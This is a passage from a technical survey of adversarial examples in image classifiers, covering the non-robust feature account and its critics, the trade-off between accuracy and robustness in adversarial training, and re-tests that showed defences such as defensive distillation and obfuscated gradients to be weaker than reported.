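| Altered towards the next label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than those for the ImageNet subset, because guessing would score 10%. In the ImageNet subset, 118 of the 203 original categories are dog breeds, so a network that recognised only dogs could score about 58%.

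The fresh network could only have scored 43.7% if the alterations contained patterns that also occur in normal pictures of the new class. Using the first network's gradient to alter a picture of a bird towards "cat" added faint patterns that real photographs of cats also contain. The fresh network learned to associate those patterns with "cat", so it could correctly classify real cats in the test set that had them.

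The earlier test scores therefore depended partly on patterns that people do not use. The accuracy was real, since these patterns predict the labels of photographs that the network has never seen, but an attacker can reverse them without any visible change. The experiment shows that such patterns are enough for 43.7% accuracy, but it does not measure how much they contribute to an ordinary network's score.

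The account also explains transfer, because networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the "next label" pictures. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove the faint patterns instead. They used a network that had gone through adversarial training to rebuild every training picture. Each new picture began as a different, randomly chosen photograph, which they changed until the network's last internal layer produced nearly the same numbers for it as for the original. Whatever remained of the random photograph had no connection with the original's label. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way, and repeated the procedure using an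 ordinary network to rebuild the pictures.

| Training method and pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

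The networks in the last two rows differ by just over two points in clean accuracy, but at ε = 0.25 one is almost useless and the other still gets nearly half the images right. Because both were trained the same way, Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the fragility depends on the data as well as the training method.

### Objections to the feature account

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019, most of them with new experiments. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations might also carry faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features alone. With the random labels, it reached 23.5% on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, so part of the 63.3% may come from such traces. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result.) With the "next label" pictures,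 it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The "next label" result is therefore the better evidence, although it is the lower of the two headline results.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from unaltered pictures with wrong labels. Wallace trained a network briefly, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, had it label all 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on those mistakes scored 49.7% on the normal test set. In another experiment, a network trained on digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled pictures classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the labels contain information about the first network, and that the second network is partly copying it.

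In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that the second network copies the first, but argue that this supports their account. If the first network tends to call green pictures frogs, the second learns from those mistakes to associate green with "frog", and that association is often correct. Copying a network's habits produces good test scores only if the habits are useful on real photographs. That seems right, but Wallace's result still makes the finding somewhat less surprising, because success after training on wrong labels is not by itself evidence that a network uses features people can't see.

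The most damaging counterexample for a simple reading of the title came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He searched for an altered picture *x′* that the target network *f* gives the wrong label *t*, while ten other networks of the same design still give it the correct label *y*:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{loss}_f(x',t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathrm{loss}_{f_i}(x',y)$$

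If a change added real traces of a cat, the other ten networks should respond to them. The second term penalises any such change, so what remains should be peculiar to the target. Nakkiran then repeated the "next label" experiment with both kinds of picture, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per value:

| Attack | Success on the target network | Success on a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the pictures, normal labels | The same, labels moved by one place |
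|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

His pictures fool the target network almost as reliably as ordinary adversarial examples, but they hardly ever transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them learns nothing useful and labels birds as cats. Even with the ordinary attack, the new network learned more from the visible animals than from the hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse when they allowed only smaller changes to the pictures. Whether a network learns more from the animals or the patterns therefore seems to depend on the details of the attack.

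Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile features. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. A network trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of only 0.01 per pixel. A network trained for just one pass through the data was robust.

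Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that such bugs exist, or to blame the dataset alone. They claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough while useful but fragile features remain. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this narrower claim. In his regularly updated reading notes, *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018), Shalizi is convinced that the fragile features exist and carry over to real photographs, but less convinced that anyone has built a network that uses only robust ones.

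Later work gives that doubt some support. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with rebuilt pictures and found a robust accuracy of only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. However, they let each value change by up to 8/255, which allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, several times the budgets in the original table. Both results can be correct, and together they suggest that rebuilding the pictures protects a network only against very small changes.

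In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether fragile features should count as features. They trained networks on the rebuilt pictures without labels, for example by having the networks fill in missing patches, and then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. To allow for differences between methods, they divided each score by the score from the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was at least 79% for pictures with robust features under every method they tried, but fell to 31% for pictures with fragile features under the worst one. Li and colleagues regard the fragile features as shortcuts that suit training with labels. This qualifies the account but does not overturn it, because test accuracy measures performance on that kind of task, and a shortcut that works on held-out photographs raises the score as much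 as any other feature.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

To count both kinds of adversarial example, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the network under attack, from different random starting weights, and measured how much an alteration changed the copies' answers. A value of 1 means the copies respond as if a real photograph from the new class had replaced the original. A value near 0 means they hardly react, so the failure is a bug in one network. On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful attacks when only the smallest alterations were allowed, and features made up most of them once the limit passed a certain size.

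The two kinds also behaved differently when Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped or slightly rotated the altered pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples, made with a large perturbation budget of 16/255, kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. Pictures made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label about 86% of the time. A weakness of the measure is that it counts anything the copies share as a feature of the data, even a quirk common to all networks of one design. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds.

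Their result fits the 2013 digit experiments, in which few changes transferred to other networks until they were enlarged. The changes that first alarmed researchers were the smallest a search could find, so a fair number of them may have exploited bugs in individual networks.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different mechanism, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a change in one disturbs others. In small artificial models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. For ResNet18, a real image network, they have evidence only that changing robustness changes superposition, which leaves open whether superposition causes that network's fragility.

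Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for the effect of fragile features on ordinary photographs, with no attacker involved. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

| Result on the unaltered image | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Both networks right | 66.1% |
| Only the ordinary network right | 10.0% |
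| Only the robust network right | 4.3% |
| Neither right | 19.6% |

The robust network misclassified about 13% of the images that the ordinary network got right. When Zhang and colleagues filtered out the finest detail in those images, the ordinary network's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 23.7%, as expected if it had relied on fine patterns. On the images that only the robust network had got right, a milder filter raised the ordinary network's accuracy from zero to 31.8%, apparently because it removed fine patterns that had misled the network.

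Some of this would happen with any two networks, though, because ordinary networks also disagree on some images. Accuracy on a set of images chosen because a network got them all wrong can also only improve when something changes. Zhang and colleagues found that cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the misled group, while a similar number of others joined it. They interpreted this as a stable property of the network and the data. The same result would appear if many of these images lay close to a decision boundary, so 13% is better treated as a rough upper limit on the share of correct answers that depended on fragile features.

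*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account from everyday photographs to medical scans. In one example, a robust network responds to stable and more anatomically meaningful parts of the image than an ordinary network does.

### Experiments on human observers

All of this assumes that networks and people make different kinds of mistakes. Goodfellow defended that assumption by pointing out that adversarial examples made for one model often fool others. If human brains made the same kind of mistake as the models, he argued, these pictures would be optical illusions for people too, and they are not.

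In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people altered pictures only briefly. Wiyatno and colleagues summarise the result as showing that examples that fool networks also fool people under such time limits. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) dropped the strict time limit and asked people to choose between altered pictures, for instance which looked more like a cat. People still more often chose the picture that had been altered to look like a cat to a network.

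These experiments weaken the strongest version of the contrast between networks and people, in which the patterns that networks use mean nothing at all to people. They also fit the idea that some adversarial changes contain real traces of the new class. But a preference in a forced choice is a much smaller effect than the failures of 2013. People choosing between two pictures of something else may favour the one with a faint trace of cat and still know that neither is a cat. AlexNet labelled the altered school bus an ostrich, a mistake that nobody with time to look at the picture would make.

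## Measurements of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness

If part of a network's test accuracy comes from faint patterns that an attacker can reverse, training the network to ignore them should make it more robust but may lower that accuracy. Researchers have measured both effects since 2017, mostly with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. Clean accuracy, which is measured on unaltered images, has nearly always fallen, and researchers still disagree about whether it has to.

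### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The first versions of adversarial training were built around a particular attack, either the slow search of 2013 or the fast gradient sign method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started instead from the property they wanted the network to have. With θ for the network's weights, they posed the problem

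$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{loss}_\theta(x+r,\,y)\right]$$

This is the robust risk, but with the smooth training loss instead of an error count, and training adjusts the weights to minimize it.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes the fast gradient sign step repeatedly and on a smaller scale:

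1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range from black to white, move it back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the final image.

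If Π stands for the correction in step 4, one round is

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}_\theta(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues altered each image in seven rounds, with ε set to 8 brightness steps out of 255 and α set to 2. They then trained the network on the altered images with ordinary gradient descent, so each weight update took eight gradient computations instead of one.

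Like the 2013 search, PGD can miss the most damaging change. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each dataset and restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each image. The final losses were all similar. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to find much higher losses, but could not rule out isolated points where the loss is far higher.

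"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reports that a wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, its accuracy on unaltered test images was 87.3%, about eight points lower. It classified 56.1% of images correctly under a one-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack using projected gradient descent (PGD). The 45.8% was the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

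The same experiments show that adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large enough network. Networks trained on one-step attacks with a large budget learned to handle those images but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training. An attack can't change a constant answer, so when a network is too small to be both stable and accurate, training can lower its worst-case loss at the expense of accuracy.

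### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Many researchers had expected adversarial training to improve clean accuracy too, because it works like training on extra, especially difficult examples. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that it does when training images are scarce, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the advantage shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones.

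To explain this, they constructed a task in which the two goals provably conflict. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1. One feature equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. Another *d* features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η is small:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

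Suppose *p* is 0.95, *d* is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on that average and largely ignore the first feature, which is right only 95% of the time.

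An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 (2η) can shift all the weak features towards the wrong label. This changes their mean from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, and their average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The same attack cannot flip the first feature, because its two values are 2 apart, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

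A cleverer combination of features cannot escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task, its robust accuracy against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When *p* is 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 76% at 96% standard accuracy and to 95% at 95% standard accuracy.

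The factor of 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. In 5% of ordinary examples, the first feature is wrong and the weak features point to the correct label. After an attack, 95% of examples have the first feature right and the weak features pointing to the wrong label. An ordinary example of the first kind looks the same as an attacked example from the opposite class, so the classifier must give both the same label. If it follows the first feature, it classifies the attacked example correctly but gets the ordinary one wrong. A classifier with an overall error of 1% can do this for at most a fifth of the 5%, which limits its accuracy under attack to a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

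More training data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with complete knowledge of the distribution. But the theorem covers one constructed distribution and applies to photographs only if they have a similar structure. Ilyas and colleagues found that photographs contain useful features that an attacker can reverse, but a classifier may be accurate without them.

### Splitting the error under attack

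A classifier can be wrong under attack for two reasons: it was already wrong about the unaltered image, or it was right but a permitted change carries the image across its decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote this as

$$R_{\text{robust}}=R_{\text{natural}}+R_{\text{boundary}}$$

and used it to design a training method called TRADES. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, they measured a robust accuracy of 47.0%. The error of 53.0% consists of 12.7 points of natural error and 40.3 points of boundary error, so most of it came from images that the network classified correctly until someone altered them.

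The equation holds for every classifier and does not by itself imply a trade-off, since both terms could be zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which no classifier can make both terms zero. Stripes of width ε along a line alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and a robust error of 50%, the lowest robust error possible in this example.

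TRADES replaces both terms with smooth losses and adds them, with a weight 1/λ on the second:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\right]$$

The first part rewards correct labels on unaltered images. The second compares the network's output for an image with its output for the altered copy, so it rewards stability whether or not the label is right. Changing the weight moves the network along the trade-off, as in these results for a small CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

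| Weight on stability (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of robust accuracy and loses less than 2 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point and loses 2. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.1, clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16% over the whole range of weights. A larger CIFAR-10 network with a weight of 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was almost ten points higher than that of the network of Mądry and colleagues, and its clean accuracy was about two points lower.

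### Whether the conflict is necessary

In the stripes example and in Tsipras and colleagues' task, the two classes touch or overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is true of real images by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest one of another class. The smallest distance among CIFAR-10 training images was 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. For MNIST it was 0.737, against a limit of 0.1. A few pairs in the other two datasets tested were closer, but these were duplicates with different labels or very noisy images.

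Yang and colleagues proved that if any two images of different classes are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than *r*. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest image. An image altered by less than *r* is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other class, so its label cannot change. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between images of different classes is 0.106, more than three times the largest change an attacker is allowed to make. They concluded that the trade-off results from present training methods and is not inherent.

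The proof is sound, but the measurements only weakly support its premise. The theorem requires a gap between all possible images of different classes, and Yang and colleagues could only measure gaps between the images in the datasets. They acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness over the whole distribution.

Applying the same measurement to the task of Tsipras and colleagues shows how weak the support is. With 10,000 weak features, two independent examples will almost certainly differ by a large amount in at least one of them. In a sample of 60,000 examples, about the size of CIFAR-10, the closest two from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, although the attacker needs a change of only 0.06. The sample would look extremely well separated, yet no classifier for that task can be both highly accurate and robust.

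Training experiments provide better evidence that the trade-off is partly avoidable. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 93% of training images correctly under attack, but only 44% of test images. Its clean accuracy was almost 100% on training images and 83.5% on test images, a much larger gap than ordinary training produced. They then added dropout, a standard way to reduce such gaps by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. For a TRADES network on CIFAR-10, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy slightly, to 84.7%. Since both figures rose, the network trained without dropout had not reached the limit of the trade-off.

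### The need for more data

The gap between training and test images suggests that robust networks need more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that this can be true for every learning method. In their task, each class is a cloud of points around a centre whose *d* coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to *d*<sup>1/4</sup>. A single labelled example is enough to train a classifier with 99% standard accuracy, but a robust classifier needs a number roughly proportional to ε²√*d*.

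A simple classifier that uses the average of *n* training examples as its weights shows where this number comes from. Each weight has an error of about σ/√*n*. For an ordinary input these errors mostly cancel, and the correct class leads by about *d*. An attacker can push every coordinate in the direction of its weight's error, so that the errors add up to about ε*d*σ/√*n*. To keep this below the lead of *d*, the classifier needs *n* to be larger than ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√*d*. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can succeed with far fewer examples. Unlike the task of Tsipras and colleagues, this one has a classifier that is both accurate and robust, and it can be learned with enough data.

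"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" also studies a task in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value removes any small change, so it does not need extra data to be robust. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, which probably explains much of the early success at robustness on MNIST and why it did not carry over to colour photographs.

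People do not need to label the extra examples. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took 500,000 unlabelled pictures that resembled CIFAR-10, had an ordinary network label them, and trained a robust network on these and the original images with the TRADES loss. Compared with TRADES on the original images alone, this raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7% and robust accuracy from 55.4% to 62.5%. In a similar experiment with photographs of house numbers, using the true labels instead of the network's raised accuracy by at most one percentage point.

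Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used far more computer-generated images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network trained on 500 million samples, about seven in eight of them generated, and reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. From hundreds of smaller training runs, they extrapolated that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% however much data and computing power went into training. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time.

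To find out why robust accuracy would level off, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the network. They could not reliably recognise the original object in 727 of them. In 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. An attack on a very robust network may have to add part of another animal to the image, whereas the changes that fool an ordinary network do not resemble any object. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%. The people would have scored about 90% on the full set, assuming they correctly identified every image that the network did. That figure may overstate people's robustness, since the attack was designed to fool the network, not people.

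The study is small, but it complicates the argument that classes are well separated. If a change of 8/255 can make people see a picture of a horse as another animal, then some pictures that people would put in different classes are within 8/255 of each other, even though no two CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes are that close.

### The cost in current models

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not what the same network would have scored after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added that baseline for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust networks with a standard set of attacks. Where possible, it compared each model with an ordinarily trained network of the same design and size.

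| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean loss of clean accuracy, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches only | Most robust model, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9) | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10) | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30) | 78.8% / 62.1% |

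About half of the matches, 94 of 184, are approximate, because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact architecture. The matching seems to have gone wrong for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The baseline for the most robust CIFAR-100 model works out at 95.34%, exactly the score that Bunzel gives for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10. A baseline from the easier dataset would inflate the loss, so 14.0 points is the safer figure, although it is based on only ten models.

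Other choices make the accuracy losses look smaller than they are. The ImageNet baselines use the original training recipes rather than later, better ones. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models trained on additional data that many of the baselines did not have. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier of any design, which scores 99.5%. A few robust models match their own baselines or beat them by less than half a point.

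The four most robust models all use a step that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) introduced in *MeanSparse*. After adversarial training, this step replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself, at each layer of the network. This erases small variations, including some that an attack introduces. On CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.7% to 75.3% and hardly changed its clean accuracy. The extra 1.6 points are less certain than the rest because the step has a slope of zero near the average. A zero slope can stall a gradient attack, as flat scores did with the PDF detectors.

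The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, but papers from 2026 still report the same problem. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes the loss of accuracy as a consistent result of adversarial training and cites theoretical reasons to doubt that it is inherent. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the trade-off "hard to handle" and lists several competing explanations for it. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues shows that a conflict can exist, and Bunzel's figures show that present methods nearly always lose accuracy. Nobody has proved that photographs have the structure the theorem requires, or trained a robust network on them that matches the accuracy of the best ordinary networks.

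### Choosing a model by its test score

For someone choosing between networks, whether the available networks show the trade-off matters more than whether it is necessary. Carmon and colleagues trained one network on the same 500,000 extra pictures in the ordinary way. It had the highest clean accuracy in their comparison, 96.4%, and a robust accuracy of zero. Anyone choosing by test score would have picked it over the network with 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy. An engineer tuning TRADES by test score would likewise choose a weight of 0.1, the least robust setting in the table.

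*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), an early survey, found a similar pattern among 18 ImageNet models that had not been trained to be robust. Models with better test accuracy were generally easier to fool. The models also differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that higher accuracy made them easier to fool.

Clean accuracy and robustness can also increase together. Among the adversarially trained networks that Carmon and colleagues compared, the one with the best clean accuracy was also the most robust, because extra data had improved both. A test score is most misleading in a comparison between ordinary and robust networks, and a buyer may not know which kind a network is unless someone has measured its robustness separately.

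A single robust accuracy figure can mislead too, because it applies to only one budget, the limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel value. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a wide CIFAR-10 network trained on a range of budgets had a clean accuracy of 94.2%. Its accuracy fell to 89.0% when an attacker could change each value by one brightness step, 69.4% for four steps and 48.3% for eight. When training included a larger share of unaltered images, the wide network's clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points and its accuracy at eight steps fell by 1.6 points. Both accuracies rose for a smaller network, so the trade-off depends on the network as well as the training method.

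Yang and colleagues point out that most inputs to a practical system are ordinary, which tempts designers to choose a more accurate network over a more robust one. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary network classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly but no attacked ones, while the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones correctly. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. If a mistake under attack is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls below 0.1%.

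## Re-tests of defences that had scored well

Researchers measured the robust accuracy of dozens of proposed defences by running a known attack on every test image and counting how many the network still classified correctly. When others re-tested these defences, nearly all the published figures turned out to be too high, and several should have been zero.

Like clean accuracy, accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since the attack may miss some changes that cause errors. A stronger attack tightens the bound by an amount that depends on how well it works on the particular network. A defence can also make an attack fail without removing any of the errors.

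### Defensive distillation

An early example is defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and others proposed as protection for ordinary neural networks. It concerns the last step of a network, which turns the scores *z* for the classes into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number *T*, called the temperature, is normally 1. The defence trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its output probabilities for the training images. A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. When in use, the second network runs at a temperature of 1. This method was meant to make the second network fit the training data less tightly and have fewer blind spots.

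In the first tests of defensive distillation, the success rate of an existing attack, which changes as few pixels as possible, fell from 95% to about 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the attack had failed. Because the formula divides the scores by 100 during training, the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. When the temperature returns to 1, these scores give one label a probability extremely close to 1. The slope of the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label. If the correct label in an ordinary network scores 5 points higher than the only other label with a non-negligible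 probability, 1 − *p* is about 0.007. With a gap of 500 points, it is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attack has no slope to follow.

Dividing all the scores by 100 restores the slopes. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so every image keeps its label and the network has the same adversarial examples as before. With this change and two minor ones, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits instead of 0.45%. It succeeded on 86% against an undefended network, although Carlini and Wagner note that they had tuned it for the distilled one.

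In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner built three new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Dividing the scores did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they could not explain why. An attack can therefore fail for unknown reasons on a network that other attacks always fool.

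Researchers call this effect gradient masking. The defence leaves an attack without useful gradients but does not remove the model's errors. Gradient masking had also occurred unintentionally in the 2013 PDF experiments, where the neural networks' scores were nearly flat.

### Detectors for altered images

Some researchers stopped trying to classify altered images correctly and tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten such detectors, taken from the first seven papers to propose them. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained detector.

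One of the detectors was a digit-recognition network with an extra class for altered images. It caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who knew everything about the network fooled it on every image, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network. An attacker who had to train a substitute network on different images still succeeded 98% of the time.

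Six of the ten detectors did considerably worse than their designers had believed, even against the uninformed attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests had. All ten failed against the fully informed attacker, although fooling a few of them on MNIST required noticeably larger changes to the images.

Another detector looked for unusual patterns of variation in the pixels. It found them on MNIST because the border pixels of real digits are almost always completely black, while those of altered digits were slightly grey. This difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. The detector had picked up a peculiarity of one dataset and of the attacks then in use.

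*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combinations of weak defences and found that they were not significantly harder to defeat than the individual defences.

### Hidden gradients at a leading conference

By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defences against strong attacks that take many gradient steps. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine papers accepted by that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the methods depended on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

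The methods hid the gradient in different ways. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero. Some other methods altered each image at random, so a gradient computed for one alteration was wrong for the next. Others passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradients vanished or became enormous. In each case, Athalye and colleagues replaced the useless gradient with an approximate one and left the network itself unchanged.

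| Defence | Data | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Replacing the image with a more typical one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Removing and reconstructing parts of the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

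The 80% in the second row should have raised suspicion when it first appeared. The same paper reported that adversarial images made for a different network reduced the accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access can use those images too, so the robust accuracy could not have been above 67%. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, or an attack that still fails on some images even when it can change them without limit.

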